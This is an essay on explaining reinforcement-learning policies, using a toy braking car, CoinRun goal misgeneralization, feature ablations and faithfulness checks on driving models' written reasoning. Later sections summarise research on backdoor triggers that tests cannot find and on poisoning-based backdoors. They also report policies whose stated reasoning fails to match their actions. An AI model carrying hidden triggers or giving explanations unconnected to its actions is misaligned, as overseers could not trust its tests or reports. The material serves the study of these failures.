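An accident investigator can learn from edited states that the car would have braked at a shorter gap or on a wetter road. The investigator usually also wants to know why it didn't brake, meaning what goal its actions served or what the network computed. A correct answer would help predict what the car will do in untested situations. But several goals or computations can lead to the same actions, so an answer may fit every test so far and still be wrong.

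### Many goals for one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning methods estimate an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A basic obstacle, described by Ng and Russell in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, is that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this set always includes a constant reward, because every policy is optimal if nothing the agent does affects its reward.

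A two-state example shows how different the candidates can be. Suppose a car is either close to the vehicle ahead or clear of it. At each step it can ease off, which leaves it clear, or accelerate, which leaves it close. Its policy is always to ease off. The table gives three reward functions, with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Reward function | Ease off when close | Ease off when clear | Accelerate when close | Accelerate when clear |
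|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| C | 145 | −5 | 0 | −200 |

Always easing off is the best policy under all three rewards. Reward A gives one point for every step that ends with the car clear. Reward B gives points once for opening a gap and subtracts the same number for closing it. Reward C subtracts 5 points for every step the car stays clear, and staying clear is optimal only because closing up loses far more points.

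Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove exactly how large the set is. Choose any number $\Psi(s)$ for each state. A reward function $R$ then has the same optimal actions as the original if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma \Psi(S')\big] \le \Psi(s),$$

with equality for the optimal actions and for no others. Reward C comes from choosing 100 for the close state and −50 for the clear one, and other choices give other reward functions.

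Knowing the margins would rule out some of these. Under A and B, easing off is worth 1 more than accelerating in both states, while under C it is worth 10 more in one state and 60 more in the other. But the margins cannot distinguish A from B. These differ by potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for some function $\Phi$ of the state (here 0 for close and 10 for clear). Potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the environment, so the difference between A and B matters little in practice.

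Other differences matter more. A fourth reward function might give a point for lifting the accelerator pedal, whatever happens next. It gives the same numbers as A because easing off always leaves the car clear. But if a fault reversed the pedal's effect, an agent that acted optimally for A would press the pedal, while one that acted optimally for the fourth reward function would still lift it. Amin and Singh separate ambiguities like this, which a changed environment can resolve, from ones that no experiment can remove. They show that if a reward function depends only on the state, an experimenter who can design any environment can recover it, up to its scale and an added constant, from fairly few experiments. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch study agents whose objective also favours some randomness in their actions. They prove that observing such an agent in sufficiently different environments, or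 under two discount factors, can identify the reward.

These results assume that the agent acts optimally for the same reward in every new environment. But if someone reverses the pedal, a trained network keeps computing the same function of its inputs instead of working out a new plan, so it may drive badly.

Any deterministic policy is optimal for a reward that gives one point each time the agent takes the action that policy would take. In this sense, even the toy car has a goal, although its action depends only on whether $2v - d + 20w$ is above 0. Attributing a goal to a policy is therefore informative only if the goal is simpler than a list of the policy's actions and correctly predicts actions in new states.

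### Moving the coin

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The coin was the only source of reward. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They still dodged the obstacles, so they had kept the skills needed to get through a level.

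No explanation based only on the training levels could have predicted this. Let $x$ be the agent's position and $c$ the coin's. If we ignore jumps, a policy of seeking the coin goes right when $c > x$ and left when $c < x$, while a policy of going right does so whatever the value of $c$. In training the coin was never behind the agent, so both policies would always go right. However many samples were taken from the training levels, the two policies' boundary maps would be identical, and a surrogate fitted to one would agree equally well with the other.

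We can test whether the policy heads for the coin wherever the coin is by editing one state. If we put the coin behind the agent and the agent runs away from it, the policy doesn't always head for the coin.

Counting coins is a weaker test, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the levels where it had been moved, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, so the trained agent's success rate is weak evidence of coin-seeking. *CoinRun* gives the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck as a plausible explanation for the small difference.

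Ruling out "seek the coin" leaves explanations other than "go right". The agent might have learned to head for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. This is evidence against the wall as its destination, but they acknowledge that other possibilities remain. For example, the agent always starts on the left, so "move away from the start" predicts the same actions as "go right". Testing the agent in mirrored levels could help distinguish these two, although a network that wasn't trained on mirrored levels might fail there for unrelated reasons.

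The passable wall also showed that a network's value estimates can fail to explain its actions. These agents have two outputs, an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent stood against the wall, but the actor kept moving right, so an expectation of more reward further right doesn't explain its behaviour. This mismatch can occur in a network with a separate actor and critic, but not in one that picks its action directly from its action values. The presence of the coin also made no discernible difference to the critic's estimate across 950 images.

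In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Nobody could have told from the training mazes whether the agent was responding to colour or shape, because the target there was always a yellow line.

Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test of whether a policy is pursuing a goal. It compares the probability that an agent pursuing one of a set of possible goals would take the policy's path with the probability that a fixed rule mapping observations to actions would take it. In a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that always walked to the goal's old position was pursuing a goal. For a policy that wandered at random after its starting point had moved, the probability was 0.07. But they scripted these policies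 and limited the possible goals to squares of the grid. They say that a useful set of goals is hard to define in large environments, where the calculation also quickly requires too much computing power.

### One function, two computations

Two policies that choose the same action for every possible input may still compute it differently. Suppose one car computes the gap it needs, $n = 2v + 20w$, and brakes when $n > d$. Another computes the usable part of the gap, $u = d - 20w$, and brakes when $2v > u$. Both conditions are equivalent to $2v - d + 20w > 0$ for all values, so the two cars take the same action in every state. Only the first car works out how much room it needs, but we can't tell which car does so by changing the inputs and observing the actions.

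To tell the two cars apart, we have to change something inside them. On a dry road with a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 10 m/s, neither car brakes. We overwrite each car's intermediate number with the value it would have at a closing speed of 20 m/s. In one car, that number is the needed gap, which becomes 40 metres. This is more than 30, so the car brakes. In the other car, it is the usable gap, which stays at 30 metres because it doesn't depend on speed. That car compares it with $2 \times 10 = 20$ and doesn't brake.

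The hard part of interpreting a neural network is finding out which internal numbers mean something. Researchers studying a CoinRun network (not one of those that Langosco and colleagues trained) found features in one of its layers that respond to particular objects, such as buzzsaws, coins and enemies. They followed these features frame by frame and could explain some of the network's rare failures. In one case, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw. The network has no memory, so it steered the agent too far to the right, into the buzzsaw. In another frame, the network's estimate of its chance of success jumped from 95 to 98 per cent because it mistook a yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin.

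To check whether the features did what they seemed to do, the researchers edited the network's weights so that later layers no longer received a chosen feature. They ran each version of the network on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that each version failed, by cause.

| Version | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
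| Original network | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Feature for left-moving enemies removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

Removing one internal feature made the agent hit buzzsaws far more often, even though they were still on the screen, and made it no worse at anything else. So the network uses this feature to avoid buzzsaws. The result is much better evidence for a claim about why the agent acts as it does than an edited screen would be.

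The explanation is still incomplete. When the researchers left the network unedited and made the buzzsaws invisible, it failed 32.20 per cent of levels because of them. The edited network failed much less often, so it must have another way of detecting buzzsaws, which the researchers didn't find.

Examining the network's internal workings also didn't fully separate the coin's effect on the estimated chance of success from the wall's. Both appear at the end of every level, so if the estimate rises by 2 points there, the network might add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The researchers suspected that correlations like this explained why some features seemed to push the estimate the wrong way. The method also depended on varied training. When two researchers rated the features of a network trained on only 100 levels, one judged 52.5 per cent of them interpretable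 and the other judged 8.75 per cent interpretable.

### Policies that write out their reasoning

Some recent driving policies write an explanation before each action. From camera images, they write a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre such as "turn right", and then output a path for the car. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways such text can be faithful.

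Mechanistic faithfulness means that the text controls the action. If we replace "keep lane" with "turn right", the car should turn right, and the camera images should not be able to override the text by influencing the action directly. Behavioural faithfulness means only that the scene, the text and the path are consistent. Foutter and colleagues check five pairs: the scene and its description, the description and the justification, the justification and the manoeuvre, the manoeuvre and the path, and the justification and the path. A text passes only if all five pairs are consistent.

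They argue that passing the check is necessary for mechanistic faithfulness but not sufficient, since a network could choose its path directly from the images and generate matching text separately. Passing is clearly not sufficient, but it is necessary only if the network uses words with their ordinary meanings. If a network always steered left because it had written "turn right", the text would control the action, but the network would still fail the check. The strict definition is also hard for a driving policy to meet, because it requires the path to depend only on the stated manoeuvre, and the words "turn right" don't contain enough information to follow a particular bend.

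Foutter and colleagues first examined 200 driving scenes, using versions of the driving model Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator compared the two versions' texts, and the researchers recorded which version planned the more accurate path. The later version often planned better even when its text was no better or was worse. This suggests that text and path are loosely connected, but it's weak evidence of unfaithfulness, because the same text can accompany an accurate or an inaccurate path.

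They then trained a critic called Pinocchio to judge the five pairs, and rewarded a driving policy for passing the critic's checks and for producing accurate paths. The table shows results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. The path error is the average distance from an expert driver's path.

| Training of the driving policy | Path error | Texts that pass all five checks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.117 | 27.7 |
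| Rewarded for accurate paths | 4.169 | 43.4 |
| Rewarded for reasoning that matches an expert's | 4.282 | 57.5 |
| Rewarded for accurate paths and Pinocchio's checks | 4.324 | 61.4 |

Even after training with Pinocchio, nearly four in ten texts contained an inconsistency. The scores are probably a little too favourable to that policy, because Google's Gemini model both labelled Pinocchio's training data and judged the final texts. Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators on roughly 87 to 95 per cent of the pairs they checked. None of these scores measures mechanistic faithfulness. Measuring it would require changing the text and checking whether the path changes to match.

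In a further test, Gemini added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes and judged whether each policy's text and path responded to them. Both responded and matched each other in 7.6 per cent of scenes (about five) for the policy trained with Pinocchio, and in 4.6 per cent (about three) for Alpamayo. Chance could easily explain this difference.

When path and text are scored separately, the path of the Pinocchio-trained policy responded to the hazard in 21 of the 66 scenes (31.8 per cent), but the text also responded and matched the path in only five of those. In the other 16, the path apparently improved, but the text did not account for the change. Either the images influenced the path without going through the text, or Gemini counted some paths as responses that would have looked the same without the hazard. Running the policy on the original scenes and comparing its paths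 would help to separate these possibilities.

Foutter and colleagues note that all these tests are open-loop, so the policy plans a path but the car never drives it. The tests therefore don't support claims about how a policy would drive, such as that one trained for consistent reasoning would avoid more accidents.

### Conditions the tests left out

Conditions can change so that the environment responds differently to the same actions, for example because the toy car's brakes have worn out. Point and region claims about when the policy applies the brakes remain true, but a conduct claim made when the brakes were new may now be false.

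Alternatively, the policy may face distribution shift, meaning inputs unlike any in its tests, as the CoinRun agents did. Claims about the tested states still hold, but they don't cover the new ones. Inferring a reward function doesn't solve this. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for many kinds of data, the reward inferred in one environment is essentially unconstrained wherever another environment responds differently to the agent's actions.

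More varied training helps if it breaks the right correlation. In the experiments of Langosco and colleagues, putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level learned to find it anywhere. But someone first had to think of moving the coin, because the original 100,000 levels varied in layout but always had the coin at the end.

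Rare triggers are harder still, because ordinary use gives no hint of them. Suppose the toy car fails to brake when the last digits of its three sensor readings form a particular nine-digit code. If the digits are otherwise random, a million random tests will miss the code 99.9 per cent of the time, and even a test that hit it would look like a one-off error. A counterfactual search that follows the slope of the car's score won't find the code either, because the score doesn't indicate when the digits are getting closer to it.

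Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that someone can hide a trigger in a model so that querying the model won't reveal it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no one without the secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. For some training methods, even someone with all the weights and the training data can't tell whether a model has such a trigger. The proofs concern classifiers, not reinforcement learning policies, and they don't show that anyone has done this to a deployed system. But a policy that chooses from a list of actions has the same form as a classifier, so passing tests shouldn't count as proof that a policy from an untrusted supplier has no hidden triggers.

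The result also limits what verifiers can do. Goldwasser and colleagues describe two classifiers that no efficient method can tell apart: a safe one, whose output never changes under small changes to the input, and an unsafe one, whose output can be changed this way on every input. An efficient verifier that approves the safe classifier must therefore approve the unsafe one too, so an efficient verifier that never approves unsafe classifiers must fail to approve some safe ones.

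Some hidden triggers are less well protected. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers triggers that an attacker installs only through the labels of training examples. A defender who has the network's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule that sets off such a trigger. This helps after an incident has supplied examples, but not if nobody has seen the trigger operate.

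### When behaviour is all we need to know

An engineer looking for faults, or a regulator deciding whether to approve a car, may not need any of these deeper explanations. If the requirement is that the car brakes at every gap up to 15 metres when closing at 10 m/s or more, a proof of that region claim is enough, whether the car computes a needed gap or a usable one. Skalse and colleagues similarly argue that identifying the exact reward function is often unnecessary, because all the plausible ones may lead to the same outcome in a given application.

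Explanations of a network's internals don't replace behavioural tests either. The evidence for the buzzsaw feature was convincing because the edited network hit more buzzsaws and did no worse elsewhere. Without that test, calling it the buzzsaw feature would have been only an interpretation of a picture, much like the stories about saliency maps that Atrey and colleagues criticized. Access to the network does, however, let a tester change its internal numbers as well as its inputs.

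I think the case for relying on behaviour is strong as long as nobody changes the policy and the conditions of use stay within what the tests or proofs covered. Otherwise, the reasons for the behaviour become important. Suppose an engineer believes the car computes the gap it needs, and multiplies that internal number by 1.5 to make the car more cautious. The number could instead be the usable gap, and the car would have passed the same acceptance test before the edit either way. If the engineer is right, the car now brakes at gaps under 30 metres instead of 20 on a dry road at 10 m/s. If the number is really the usable gap, the car waits until the gap is about 13 metres.
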